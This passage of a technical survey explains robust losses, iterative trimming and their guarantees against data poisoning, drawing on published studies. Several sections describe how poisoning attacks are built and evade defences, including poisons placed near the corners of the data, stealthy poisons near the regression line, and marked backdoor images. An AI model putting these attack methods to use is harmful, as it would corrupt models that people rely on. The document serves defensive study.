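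In every case the weight depends only on the example's loss, so a poisoned example with a small loss gets nearly full weight whichever kernel the developer picks. Writing the weights out explicitly allows the developer to use other information too. Black and Rangarajan, for example, add constraints that express how outliers tend to be arranged in an image. A developer could also require all documents from one website to share a weight, which is impossible with a loss that scores each document separately.

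### Fit, reweight, refit

Choosing the parameters and the weights together is hard, but choosing either is much easier while the other stays fixed. This suggests a simple algorithm:

1. Fit the model with every weight equal to 1.
2. Compute each example's loss f and set its weight to σ′(f).
3. Refit the model with the new weights, then return to step 2 until little changes.

Reweighting chooses the weights that minimise the overall objective for the current model, and refitting lowers the weighted loss for the current weights. Neither step can raise the objective, so the robust loss never increases from one round to the next. The algorithm can still stop at a local minimum.

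With squared loss, this procedure is iteratively reweighted least squares. *Globally-convergent Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Regression Problems* (Mukhoty, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2020) studies a version for linear regression that weights each example by 1/|r|. Since r²/|r| = |r|, it minimises the sum of absolute residuals. An example that fits perfectly would get an infinite weight, so in practice the algorithm caps the weights at some value M. With the cap, it minimises a rescaled Huber loss whose threshold is 1/M.

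### Keeping the examples with the lowest loss

A truncated loss adds a fixed penalty for each dropped example, without fixing how many are dropped. With a trimmed loss, the developer instead chooses what fraction α of the examples to keep, and the loss is the sum over that fraction, leaving out the examples with the largest losses. In linear regression, the model with the lowest trimmed loss can have a breakdown point of one half, but finding that model is hard in general.

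*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) gives an algorithm that trains on all the data, keeps the fraction α of examples with the lowest loss, retrains on those, and repeats. TRIM, a defence against poisoning in regression, works similarly.

Fixing the number of examples kept avoids one problem with a fixed cutoff. In the six-number example, a search with a cutoff of 2 gets stuck at the mean because every value lies beyond the cutoff. Keeping the five best-fitting values removes only the poison at 100, and the next fit is 10.

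A neural network can eventually fit wrong labels, which would make its losses useless for selection. But Shen and Sanghavi found that early in training, networks were more accurate on clean examples than on bad ones, whether the problem was random label errors, systematic label errors, irrelevant images or backdoors. In the first four rounds on CIFAR-10, they therefore stopped training early, and they trained fully in later rounds. They also restarted the network from random parameters in each round so that a bad earlier fit would have less influence.

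Shen and Sanghavi's label experiments included systematic errors, in which all mislabelled examples from a class get the same wrong label. These errors mislead a classifier more than random ones because they all push it in the same direction. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Shen and Sanghavi set α five percentage points below the true clean fraction, which a real defender would have to estimate.

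| Label errors | Clean labels | Ordinary training | Iterative trimming | Training on clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 60% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| Systematic | 80% | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Random | 30% | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| Random | 50% | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| Random | 90% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

Trimming helped in every row, although a large gap remained when many labels were wrong. Repeating the selection also helped. On a small sample of MNIST with 40% systematic errors, accuracy was 66.7% with ordinary training, 74.3% after one round of trimming and 85.0% after five. When only 10% of the MNIST labels were wrong, trimming made almost no difference.

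The backdoor test also used CIFAR-10. Shen and Sanghavi picked a target class and poisoned 5% of it with images from another class, each marked with a small X or L and labelled as the target. About 0.5% of the whole dataset was therefore poisoned. They kept 98% of the data, so the algorithm could discard about four times as many images as were poisoned. In four trials with different pairs of classes, an ordinary classifier assigned between 96.3% and 98.1% of marked test images to the target class. Trimming reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.3%, and accuracy on normal images stayed at about 90%.

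The defence performed poorly without early stopping, which makes sense because the mark is easy to learn and a network that has learned it fits the poisoned images well. The test also used an existing attack, whose designers had no reason to keep the early loss of their images low.

### Letting the cutoff follow the fit

A fixed cutoff is difficult to choose because losses are large at the start of training and fall as the model improves. The Adaptive Alternation Algorithm, which Talak and colleagues propose, adjusts the cutoff during training. It takes one or more gradient steps on the weighted ordinary loss, recomputes the weights from the new losses, and every few rounds resets c so that

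average of σ′(f) over the examples = ζ

The constant ζ is the fraction of the data that the developer expects to be clean. The reason for this rule is that each weight can serve as an estimate of the probability that its example is clean, so the weights should add up to the number of clean examples. Raising c never lowers any weight, so a binary search finds the right value of c quickly.

With a truncated kernel, the rule keeps the fraction ζ of examples with the lowest losses, which is iterative trimming. With a smooth kernel such as Geman-McClure, the total weight is the same, but each example's weight decreases gradually as its loss increases. The total stays fixed even when the algorithm picks the wrong examples, so any weight on poisoned examples leaves less for clean ones.

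Talak and colleagues first tested the algorithm on linear regression with 1,000 examples, adding large random errors to between 0% and 90% of the recorded values. The errors averaged out to zero, and training on the full dataset at every step recovered the correct solution even with ordinary squared loss. Training on one example at a time did not converge, because each outlier changed the parameters too much. The adaptive algorithm made these changes smaller and came closer to the correct solution. It also outperformed ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with randomly replaced labels.

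Talak and colleagues also experimented with Nerfacto, a program that learns a three-dimensional scene from photographs and then draws it from new viewpoints. They added random noise to the camera rays of a chosen fraction of the training pixels. With 80% of the pixels corrupted, ordinary training produced no recognisable image, while the adaptive algorithm with a truncated kernel produced a good view of the scene. The algorithm still worked well at 90%.

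The algorithm worked here even though most of the data was bad, because the corruption was random, so the corrupted pixels were not consistent with any other scene.

### When the first fit is already poisoned

The alternating algorithms select examples by their loss under the current model, and the first model has usually learned from the poison. If that model fits the poison better than it fits the clean data, the first selection removes clean examples and the next model fits the poison even better.

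This happens in the earlier four-point example, with clean examples at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and the poison at (100, 0). The first fit is almost flat, so iterative trimming that keeps three of the four examples drops (3, 3). Refitting to the other three gives a slope of 0.0005. (3, 3) still has the largest residual, so the algorithm drops it again and stops. The squared residuals of the kept examples add up to about 5, whereas dropping the poison instead would have made the sum zero. The trimmed loss is therefore lowest for the right selection, but the algorithm doesn't find it.

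Poisoned examples can also get high weights by all fitting the same false model. Mukhoty and colleagues describe an adversary who picks a false model and sets all the corrupted values to match it. If iteratively reweighted least squares starts near that model, the corrupted examples have tiny residuals and get enormous weights, which keep the fit there. This can happen even though the sum of absolute residuals is convex and so has no false minima. In their experiments, which started at the false model, capping the weights at about 10¹² left the algorithm stuck there for a long time. A cap of about 1 let it escape, but it then settled on an inaccurate fit.

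Shen and Sanghavi found a similar failure when they trained an image generator on a mix of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The digits were the clean data, and the algorithm selected images by the loss of the network that scores how real an image looks. When 20% of the images showed clothing, the share of digits in the selected data fell to 77% and then rose to 100% by the fifth round. With 40% clothing, the algorithm filtered out the digits and kept the clothing, even though digits were still the majority. The corrupted pixels in Nerfacto made up twice as large a share of the data but did less harm, because they had no common pattern for a model to learn.

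One remedy is graduated non-convexity. Like Barron's suggestion, it starts with a nearly convex loss and makes it more robust in stages. Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019), in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, do this for Geman-McClure loss by multiplying c by a large number, which makes all the weights nearly equal, and then reducing that number to 1. In robotics tasks such as aligning two sets of three-dimensional points, their method withstood 70–80% outliers without an initial guess. But they cannot guarantee that it finds the best fit. It fails to do so in the four-point example because the first stage is almost ordinary least squares, which gives the poisoned example the smallest residual, and that example still has the smallest residual at every later stage.

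The duality does not remove this difficulty. *An Adaptive Graduated Nonconvexity Loss Function for Robust Nonlinear Least Squares Solutions* (2023) notes that rewriting the problem with weights doesn't solve a highly non-convex problem from a poor starting point. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, Antonante and colleagues prove that no reasonably fast algorithm can find the outliers in the worst case, even approximately. This holds even if the developer knows how many outliers there are, or if the clean data fit perfectly.

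### Convergence with arbitrary outliers

Some guarantees are still possible when the clean data are well behaved. Mukhoty and colleagues prove one for a version of iteratively reweighted least squares that starts with a low cap on the weights and raises it in stages. The low cap stops corrupted examples from dominating early on, and the clean majority moves the fit towards the true coefficients. As the fit improves, a higher cap lets clean examples gain much larger weights than corrupted ones.

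The staged algorithm reaches the true coefficients from any starting point, provided that the first cap is low enough for the distance between the two. The adversary must choose which examples to corrupt before seeing the data, but can then set their recorded values with full knowledge of the inputs and the true model. If the inputs follow a normal distribution and the clean values contain no noise, the algorithm tolerates a contamination rate of at least 19%. With ordinary noise in the clean values, the proven rate falls to about 8%, and the remaining error is of the same order as the noise. The tolerable rate is lower still if the adversary sees the data before choosing which examples to corrupt.

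Shen and Sanghavi prove that iterative trimming also works in linear regression when the corrupted values are arbitrary. Each round at least halves the distance to the true coefficients, apart from a term proportional to the noise. That term doesn't vanish with more data. The theorem requires α to be below the true clean fraction, which must itself exceed an unspecified constant. They also prove a result for data that come from several competing linear models. This result can apply to smaller clean fractions, but the search must start close enough to the right model.

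Both guarantees assume that the adversary changes only the recorded values. The inputs must be clean and spread out enough that every large subset determines the coefficients well. The poison at (100, 0) violates this condition, so neither theorem contradicts the four-point example.

Fewer results cover redescending losses. According to *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025), earlier analyses of reweighting with a family of sub-linear losses proved only local convergence, which requires the search to start near the answer. The paper proves global convergence for a different non-convex problem, that of finding a low-dimensional subspace that fits the clean data.

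Talak and colleagues analyse a much wider class of models and place no limit on how the outliers are distributed. They treat each outlier as adding some vector h to the gradient that a clean version of the example would have had. Their algorithm gets close to the lowest achievable loss on clean data if, throughout training,

average of σ′(f)² · ‖h‖² over the outliers < M

for some constant M, with a suitably small step size. Ordinary training has the same condition without the factor σ′(f)². Since that factor is at most 1, the robust kernel enlarges the region of parameters in which training makes reliable progress.

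The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the clean data. The clean loss must have no poor local minima, and following the average clean gradient must not raise the loss of any single clean example. More importantly, the theorem assumes without proof that training stays inside the favourable region. Talak and colleagues could not connect the size of this region to the contamination rate, so they give no breakdown point. The kernel enlarges the region only if the outliers have high losses. A poisoned example that the model fits well has a σ′(f) close to 1, so it disturbs training almost as much as it would with an ordinary loss.

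## What can be proved against an adversary who chooses the poisoned examples?

A robust loss's guarantee depends mainly on what the adversary can change. If the adversary can change only the labels, even convex losses such as Huber's come close to the lowest error any method can achieve. If the adversary can also choose the inputs, one poisoned example can move a convex fit arbitrarily far. It matters little whether the adversary adds that example to the training set or replaces a clean one with it.

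The table shows what can be proved for linear regression with p normally distributed inputs and noise of standard deviation σ. It draws mostly on *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The entries ignore constant and logarithmic factors, except in the first row, where the logarithm matters. They also leave out the ordinary sampling error, σ√(p/n), which remains even when all the data are clean.

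| What the adversary does | Lowest possible error | Error with absolute or Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the labels of a random fraction ε | σε/√log(nε²/p + e) | σε |
| Changes the labels of any fraction ε it picks | σε | σε |
| Adds whole examples, up to a fraction ε | σε | No limit |
| Replaces any fraction ε of the examples | σε | No limit |

### One extreme input

In linear regression, the pulls of all the examples cancel at the coefficients with the lowest total loss:

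ψ(r₁)·x₁ + ψ(r₂)·x₂ + … + ψ(rₙ)·xₙ = 0

Each example therefore pulls on the coefficients with force ψ(r)·x. A robust loss limits ψ(r), but nothing limits x.

For example, suppose we fit a line through the origin to a single input variable, using Huber loss with threshold k. If S is the sum of the sizes of the clean inputs, the combined pull of the clean examples is at most kS. Now suppose the adversary adds one example whose input x₀ is larger than S. At the fitted line, its pull balances that of the clean examples, so ψ(r₀)·x₀ is at most kS and ψ(r₀) is smaller than k. Under Huber loss, the residual r₀ must then also be smaller than k. The fitted line therefore passes within k of the poisoned example, whatever output the adversary gives it.

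With clean examples at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), S is 6. If k is 1, adding a poisoned example at (7, 7000) changes the slope from 1 to about 1,000. With absolute loss, the line passes exactly through the poisoned example. The same argument works for every convex loss whose pull levels off, and a convex loss whose pull keeps growing is already vulnerable to a single extreme label. The adversary can choose an input larger than S no matter how large the clean dataset is, so the breakdown point is zero.

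One remedy is to give each example a second weight, w(x), that falls as the input x gets larger, so that w(x)·x stays bounded. The *Short course on robust statistics* shows that this limits the effect of any single example. The weight also reduces the influence of clean examples with unusual inputs, which can be the most informative.

### How a bounded loss can tolerate almost half

Bounded losses can survive extreme inputs, as a simple count shows. Suppose that the loss of one example never exceeds 1 and that o of the n examples are poisoned. At the true coefficients, the poisons cost at most o in total, and the clean examples add some smaller amount s for their ordinary noise. At coefficients very far from the truth, nearly every clean example has a huge residual and costs almost 1, so the total is at least about n − o. The far-off fit therefore cannot have the lowest total as long as

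n − o > o + s

If s is small, this holds until almost half the data are poisoned, whatever inputs and labels the adversary picks. Hammouda and colleagues likewise report a breakdown point of up to 0.5 for redescending losses.

The count depends on choosing a cutoff that suits the spread of the clean data. In the earlier case of three clean examples, poison at (100, 0) and a biweight loss, a cutoff of 0.5 gives the lowest total loss at the correct slope of 1. A cutoff of 10 raises the ceiling on each example's loss to 16.7, which is also the total loss at the correct slope. The flat line's total loss is only 6.5, because residuals of 1, 2 and 3 are small relative to the cutoff. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the flat line over the correct slope, even though the data are the same.

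The developer therefore needs an estimate of the clean spread that the adversary cannot inflate. MM-estimation, which Victor Yohai introduced in 1987, makes an initial fit, computes a robust measure of the spread of its residuals, and then minimises a bounded loss whose cutoff is a multiple of that spread. The initial fit must also withstand extreme inputs, so it can be the fit with the lowest trimmed loss but not one that minimises squared or absolute loss.

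That fit is hard to compute. Finding the best 10 of 100 examples to drop means choosing among about 17 trillion subsets, and some versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Iterative trimming is fast, but if it stops at a local minimum, the counting argument gives no protection.

### Poisons at an ordinary distance

When each example has many input features, the adversary doesn't need extreme values. Suppose clean points come from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. The squared distance of a point from the centre is the sum of d squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so a typical point lies about √d from the centre. With d = 10,000, nearly all points lie at a distance between 98 and 102.

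Suppose an adversary places a fraction ε of the data at the point whose coordinates are all 1. This point is exactly √d, or 100, from the centre. The poisons move the mean by ε in each coordinate, a total distance of ε√d. If 1% of the data are poisoned, the mean moves by 1, whereas the lowest possible error is on the order of 0.01.

No test of a single point's distance can find these poisons, because their distance is typical, and so is each of their coordinates. A robust loss applied to the distance, as in the geometric median, gives them about the same weight as clean points. Taking the median of each coordinate does slightly worse than the mean in this example, because each median moves by about 0.0127, for a total shift of 1.27. The adversary can also avoid obvious duplicates by putting half of each poison's distance in a shared direction and the rest in random directions, which still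 produces half the shift.

The same thing happens in regression. With p features of ordinary size, each poisoned example can contribute a gradient of length up to about k√p under Huber loss. If all the poisoned examples' gradients point in the same direction, they shift the coefficients by an amount proportional to ε√p. Limiting the length of each example's feature vector to that of a typical clean one doesn't prevent this.

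Some estimators, such as the Tukey median, avoid the factor of √d. For each candidate centre, the Tukey median counts the points on each side of every hyperplane through it, then picks the candidate whose smallest count is largest. Poisoned examples can change each count by at most their own number, however far away they are. Its error is about ε + √(d/n), but its computing time grows like n^(d−1), according to the *Short course*.

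Maximising regression depth applies the same idea to regression. For a candidate set of coefficients, it counts the examples whose fit would improve with a small change in each possible direction. Each example counts only once, however large its residual or input. The error is of order σ(√(p/n) + ε), which is the best possible when the adversary adds whole examples, but the computation is again infeasible in high dimensions.

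Faster methods examine many points together. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the poisons raise the variance in their shared direction from 1 to about 100. SEVER, a defence for general machine-learning models, checks the gradients for this kind of excess variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite polynomial-time regression algorithms that come close to the best possible error even when the adversary replaces examples. When the adversary only adds examples, one of these algorithms reaches the optimal order of error in close to linear time. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) calls linear regression under both kinds of contamination well understood, although a gap remains between the best possible methods and the best fast ones when the developer doesn't know how the clean inputs vary together. All these methods use information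 about the inputs that a function of the residual alone can't provide.

### Trimming when only the labels are poisoned

An adversary who can change only labels has to use the inputs already in the dataset. If those inputs point in many directions, even a carefully chosen subset cannot pull the fitted model in one direction as strongly as inputs the adversary wrote could.

*Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) used this to prove a guarantee for TORRENT, a form of iterative trimming that in each round keeps the fraction 1 − β of examples with the smallest residuals. The adversary may look at the inputs, clean labels and noise before deciding which labels to change and by how much.

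A corrupted label survives a round of trimming only if its residual is no larger than that of some clean example that the algorithm dropped. If the current fit is fairly good, the surviving corruptions must be fairly small, so the next fit is better. This works if a small group of examples cannot outweigh the rest. Let Λ be the largest sum of squared inputs, measured in any direction, over any group of βn examples, and let λ be the smallest such sum over any group of (1 − β)n. The proof requires

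(1 + √2) · Λ/λ < 1

so Λ/λ must be below about 0.41. In the four-point example with the poison at (100, 0), a single example gives Λ = 10,000 and the other three give λ = 14, for a ratio of about 714.

Normally distributed inputs satisfy the condition with high probability if β is below 1/65, or about 1.5%, and the dataset is large enough compared with p. If the clean labels contain no noise and the corrupted fraction is at most β, the algorithm then converges to exactly the right coefficients. Mukhoty and colleagues proved a much higher limit of 19% for reweighting, but their adversary had to pick which examples to corrupt before seeing the data.

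In simulations, TORRENT tolerated far more corruption than the theorem's 1.5%, and had lower errors than a convex competitor at every rate up to 50%. But Bhatia and colleagues corrupted labels at random positions by random amounts, so the simulations don't show how much corruption beyond 1.5% TORRENT would tolerate against the theorem's adversary.

When labels contain ordinary noise, the early guarantees for this kind of trimming only limited the error to the order of σ, even if very few labels were corrupted. In *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, Awasthi, Das and colleagues reduced this to the order of σε·log(1/ε), where ε is the fraction of labels corrupted. When ε is 1%, ε·log(1/ε) is about 0.046. Their method first removes the labels with the largest magnitudes, then alternates between keeping the examples to which the model assigns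 the highest likelihood and refitting. They prove that the coefficients are close to the true ones wherever the method stops, even if it hasn't found the best subset. Similar bounds hold for models of counts and of yes-or-no outcomes. If the adversary can also corrupt inputs, the developer must first filter out unusual ones, and the proof then assumes that the developer knows the covariance of the clean inputs.

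No method can guarantee recovery of the true model once an adversary who knows the inputs can corrupt half the labels. The adversary can relabel half the data to match a false model, and the result looks the same as if the false model were true and the other half were corrupted. Corruptions that don't depend on the inputs cannot all agree on a false model. For that case, Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, give an estimator that approaches the true coefficients even as the corrupted fraction approaches 100%. Their result applies to faulty sensors more than to poisoners, who can usually see the inputs they are labelling.

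### When large inputs help

Large inputs are dangerous if an adversary can write them, but clean ones are useful because a label that is wrong by a fixed amount shifts the slope by only that amount divided by the input. For regression with one input, Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore discard every example whose input is smaller than a threshold t and minimise the absolute loss on the rest. This reduces the error from poisoning from about σε to σε/t. As the dataset grows, t can grow slowly while leaving enough examples for a good fit, so the error goes to zero even if 10% of the labels stay corrupted.

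Discarding short inputs doesn't work in high dimensions, where nearly all inputs have the same length. The developer has to look for large values in every direction separately, which Diakonikolas and colleagues do with a modified regression depth. Their method achieves the error in the first row of the table, and they prove that no method can do better. The improvement over σε grows slowly with the number of examples. With 10 inputs and ε = 10%, the divisor is about 2.6 for a million examples and 4.6 for a trillion.

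It also requires the corrupted labels to be chosen at random, although the adversary can set their values after seeing the inputs. An adversary who also chooses which labels to corrupt can keep the error on the order of σε, no matter how much data there is.

Even against the weaker adversary, fast algorithms probably can't get below an error of σε. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove this limit for statistical query algorithms, which learn about the data only through approximate averages. Gradient descent and many methods that minimise a sum of losses work this way. To reach an error of σδ, with δ much smaller than ε, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that estimating them would take about p raised to a multiple of (ε/δ)² examples. This is strong evidence that the limit holds for fast algorithms in general, but not a proof. Absolute loss, which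 a standard linear program can minimise, already matches this probable limit when the inputs are clean.

### Poisoning the neighbourhood of one input

So far the model has been linear, and every training example helps to determine it. A more flexible model relies on the examples near the point where it is predicting, and an adversary can concentrate the poison there. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, study this for kernel regression, which predicts the value at a point from the training examples within a distance h. Ordinary kernel regression takes a weighted average of those examples' labels, while Zhao and Wan minimise a weighted Huber loss.

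Their adversary knows everything, including the true function and the algorithm, and can change any q of the N labels. They assume that the function has a limited slope, that the inputs are spread over the whole region without sparse patches, and that large noise is rare. In d dimensions, about N·h^d examples lie within distance h of any point. If all q poisoned examples are among them, they make up about q/(N·h^d) of the total, and Huber loss limits how much each one can shift the estimate. A larger h lowers this fraction but also smooths out more of the detail in the estimated function.

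With the best h, the largest error at any point is of the order of

(q/N)^(1/(d+1)) + N^(−1/(d+2))

apart from logarithmic factors. Zhao and Wan prove that no method can improve on this. The first term is discouraging for anyone trying to protect individual predictions. If 0.1% of the labels are poisoned, it is about 0.03 with one input but 0.53 with ten. Any defence that does much better with many inputs must assume more about the function than a limit on its slope.

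The Huber method controls the average squared error less well. In one case with 10,000 training examples, the adversary concentrates its changes around two points. The fit remains good with 500 changed labels. With 2,000, a fifth of the data, poisoned examples are the majority around each point, and the fitted curve has large spikes there.

Zhao and Wan remove the spikes by replacing the fitted curve with the closest curve, by total absolute difference, that stays within the slope limit. This uses the reliable parts of the curve to correct the poisoned parts, and makes the average squared error nearly optimal for any q. The correction takes a lot of computation with many inputs, and the developer must know the slope limit.

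### Flipped labels and the hinge loss

For classification, the best guarantee here is for a convex loss, the hinge loss. It is max(0, 1 − z), where z is the classifier's score for the recorded label, so it is zero for examples the classifier gets right by a margin of at least 1 and grows linearly as z falls below 1. Talwar (2020) proves in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* that a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss can withstand an adversary who flips a constant fraction of the labels. Its error on clean data can be far smaller than the fraction flipped.

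The proof compares how strongly the clean and poisoned examples pull on the classifier. If the classifier gets a clean example wrong and the clean data are dense enough, many other clean examples have similar scores, and all of them pull towards the correct classifier. The poisoned examples must cancel this pull. With inputs of length at most 1, 100,000 poisoned examples can exert a combined pull of 100,000 if the adversary writes their inputs, because they can all pull in the same direction. If the adversary can only flip labels and the inputs have 10,000 dimensions, their combined pull is only around 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

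The assumptions are fairly strong. The clean classes must be separated by a margin somewhat larger than 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, and each class must be a mixture of a few evenly spread clouds of points centred near the origin. When the adversary can write whole examples, the tolerable fraction of poisoned examples falls to the order of the margin, which may be only a few percent in 10,000 dimensions. Talwar cites an earlier proof by Long and Servedio that no convex loss can do better than this in the worst case.

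Without such assumptions, the problem is hard for every loss. With adversarial labels and arbitrary inputs, even finding a linear classifier whose error is within a large factor of the best one is computationally intractable under standard hardness assumptions. Talwar's theorem covers some non-convex losses but not redescending ones, because the proof requires misclassified clean examples to keep influencing the classifier. If the poison had already pushed the classifier far enough in the wrong direction, a redescending loss would reduce the influence of exactly those examples.

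## What happened when robust regression was attacked?

The guarantees for trimming and bounded losses depend on clean inputs, a good starting point, or more computation than most developers have. Experiments show how practical methods perform without those conditions. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. Its attack raised one model's error sixty-fold, and the error was even larger with Huber regression.

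### Drug doses, loans and house prices

The study used three public datasets. The first has records of 5,700 patients and the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, that each one needed. The second has the interest rates of loans from an online lender, and the third has the sale prices of 1,460 houses. Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each, used a third of them for training, and scaled every input and recorded value to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker could add examples with any values in that range, and these made up 4% to 20% of the training set.

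The attacker knew the training data and the model, but designed the poisons against a model with no defence. The attack adjusted each poison's inputs and recorded value to make the model's error as large as possible. Poisons designed on a separate sample of similar data usually did about as much damage, so an attacker doesn't need the exact training set.

The attack multiplied the mean squared error on house prices by 60 for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The largest increase for any model and dataset was a factor of 156. For half the patients, poisoning 8% of the warfarin data changed the dose predicted by LASSO, a similar model, by at least 75%, and poisoning 20% changed it by at least 139%.

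Huber regression had 3.28 times the error of the undefended ridge model, even though Jagielski and colleagues tried five thresholds and reported the best result. They also tested RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data until it finds one that fits most of the other examples. It reduced the damage, but its error was still 4.66 times that of the clean model. RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", trains with and without each example and discards those that make predictions worse on a validation sample. Its error was 18% higher than that of the undefended model. RONI tests examples one at a time, so it can miss a group of poisons that each do little harm alone. Its validation sample can also contain poison.

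Jagielski and colleagues say these failures occurred because their poisons resemble clean data, which is only partly convincing. The poisons stay within the range of the clean data, but the most effective ones lie near the corners of that range, far from the original regression line. Inputs near a corner can also be unusual, and Huber loss does not limit the influence of unusual inputs.

### TRIM and its guarantee

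The defence that worked was TRIM, a form of iterative trimming that Jagielski and colleagues proposed in the same paper. If the training set contains n clean examples and p poisons, TRIM first fits the model to n examples chosen at random. It then repeatedly refits the model to the n examples with the smallest residuals, until the loss on them stops falling.

TRIM must stop eventually because the loss falls in every round before the last and the number of subsets of n examples is finite. In practice it took a few dozen rounds at most. Its error was no more than 1% above that of the clean model for every attack, model and dataset. In the most extreme comparison, Huber's error was about 1,300 times larger than TRIM's.

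However, TRIM requires the number of poisoned examples as an input. The experiments used the correct number, which a real developer would have to guess.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds whatever inputs and recorded values the adversary chooses. It concerns the model with the lowest possible trimmed loss. For at least n − p of the clean examples, this model's mean squared error is at most

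n/(n − p) × (the clean model's error on the clean data)

leaving aside any penalty on the coefficients. The bound follows from a simple comparison. The n clean examples are one of the subsets that trimming could keep, so the best subset and its model must have a total loss no higher than the clean model's total loss on the clean data. The best subset contains at most p poisons, and therefore at least n − p clean examples. Their share of the loss cannot exceed the total, and dividing by n − p gives the bound.

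If 20% of the training set is poisoned, the error on at least three quarters of the clean examples is guaranteed to be at most 1.33 times the clean model's error. At 40%, the guarantee covers only a third of the clean examples, and the factor rises to 3. The remaining clean examples have no guarantee, so if they include all the houses of one unusual type, the model could be badly wrong about every such house.

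TRIM may also fail to find the model that the theorem describes. In the earlier four-point example, with the poison at (100, 0), TRIM finds the correct slope only if the three points it randomly starts with exclude the poison.

### Poisons that stay near the line

An attacker who only wants to do damage produces poisons far from the clean data, which suits a defence that removes large residuals. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, consider an attacker who also wants to avoid detection, because a developer who notices the poison may throw away the whole dataset. The attacker maximises

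a × damage − (1 − a) × detectability

where a is between 0 and 1. At a = 1 only damage matters, and at a = 0.1 the attacker cares mostly about staying hidden.

The measure of detectability uses the clean regression line and the standard deviation σ of the clean residuals. For a single poison with residual r from that line, the measure is proportional to (r² − σ²)², so it is zero when the poison lies exactly one standard deviation from the line. With normal noise, about a third of clean examples lie at least that far away, so neither a Huber threshold nor a biweight cutoff of ordinary size would have much effect on such a poison. For a group of poisons, the measure is zero only if they all lie on the same side of the line, so it also favours poisons that pull the fitted line in the same direction.

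This attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues allow it to poison up to 45% of the training set, a much higher rate than in the 2018 study. They argue that this is realistic for data from industrial sensors, because many devices come from the same few suppliers and share the same weaknesses. An attacker who can compromise one device can compromise many with little extra effort, and can then make a smaller change to each reading.

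The attack was tested on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. Stealthier attacks did less damage to undefended models, but they also made the defences less useful. At the stealthier setting of a = 0.1, models that used TRIM, Huber regression or SEVER, which checks gradients, mostly had larger errors than models with no defence. Huber regression did poorly at every level of stealth on three of the four datasets. Even at a = 1, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. Tests on small neural networks gave similar results, and on the loan data the defences did worse than they had with linear models.

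Part of this failure comes from how the defences were set up. TRIM and SEVER always discarded 40% of the training set, whatever the true contamination rate. With 10% poison, at least three quarters of what they discarded was clean, and with 45% poison, some poison had to remain. But the 40% setting was the same for stealthy and damaging attacks, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

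A simpler test avoided the problem by giving TRIM the exact number of poisoned examples. The clean data followed a line of slope 0.8, with inputs between −5 and 5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. TRIM removed the poisoned examples when they made up 20% of the data, but began to miss some at about 24%.

### How the poisons capture the fit

Suppose six clean examples lie on the line y = x, with inputs 1 through 6. An adversary adds four poisoned examples at (6, 12). Their input is not unusual, because one of the clean examples also has input 6.

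Least squares through the origin now gives a slope of 1.61. The poisons have residuals of 2.3, while the clean examples at 4, 5 and 6 have residuals of magnitude 2.5, 3.1 and 3.7. A developer who knows there are four poisons and drops the four worst-fitting examples will remove those three clean examples and only one poison. The next fit has a slope of 1.89, and the four largest residuals all belong to clean examples. After one more round, the algorithm settles at a slope of 1.97 and keeps all four poisons but only two clean examples.

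Convex robust losses fail here too. Absolute loss gives a slope of exactly 2, so the line passes through the poisoned examples, and Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives 1.86. Least squares comes closest to the true line. Under squared loss, the clean examples pull harder on the line the further it moves from them. A robust loss limits that pull and trimming removes it, so there is less to hold the line back once it starts moving towards the poisoned examples.

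The poisons do this damage because they all pull the fitted line in the same direction. If two of them were at (6, 0) instead, every poison would still be 6 away from the true line, but their pulls would cancel. Least squares would give a slope of exactly 1, and trimming would then remove all four.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest the same explanation for TRIM's failure above 24%. As the share of poisoned examples rises, the model shifts towards them, until the clean examples have errors at least as large and a high loss becomes a sign that an example is clean.

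### BayesClean

Their own defence, BayesClean, first fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each input a prediction and a standard deviation, s. The variance s² is the sum of the estimated noise in the data and the uncertainty about the coefficients. BayesClean keeps examples within 0.5s of their predictions, flags those between 0.5s and 1.5s for inspection, and rejects the rest, so the number it discards is not fixed. In the experiments it rejected the flagged examples too.

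BayesClean estimates the noise from the poisoned dataset. When no line fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, the estimate rises and the band around the predictions widens. If poison has moved the fit, BayesClean therefore discards fewer clean examples than it would with a fixed band.

In the example with four poisons at (6, 12), the band extends about 1.3 on either side of the prediction at that input. The poisons have residuals of 2.3, so BayesClean rejects all of them. It also rejects four of the clean examples, but the remaining two give the correct slope of 1.

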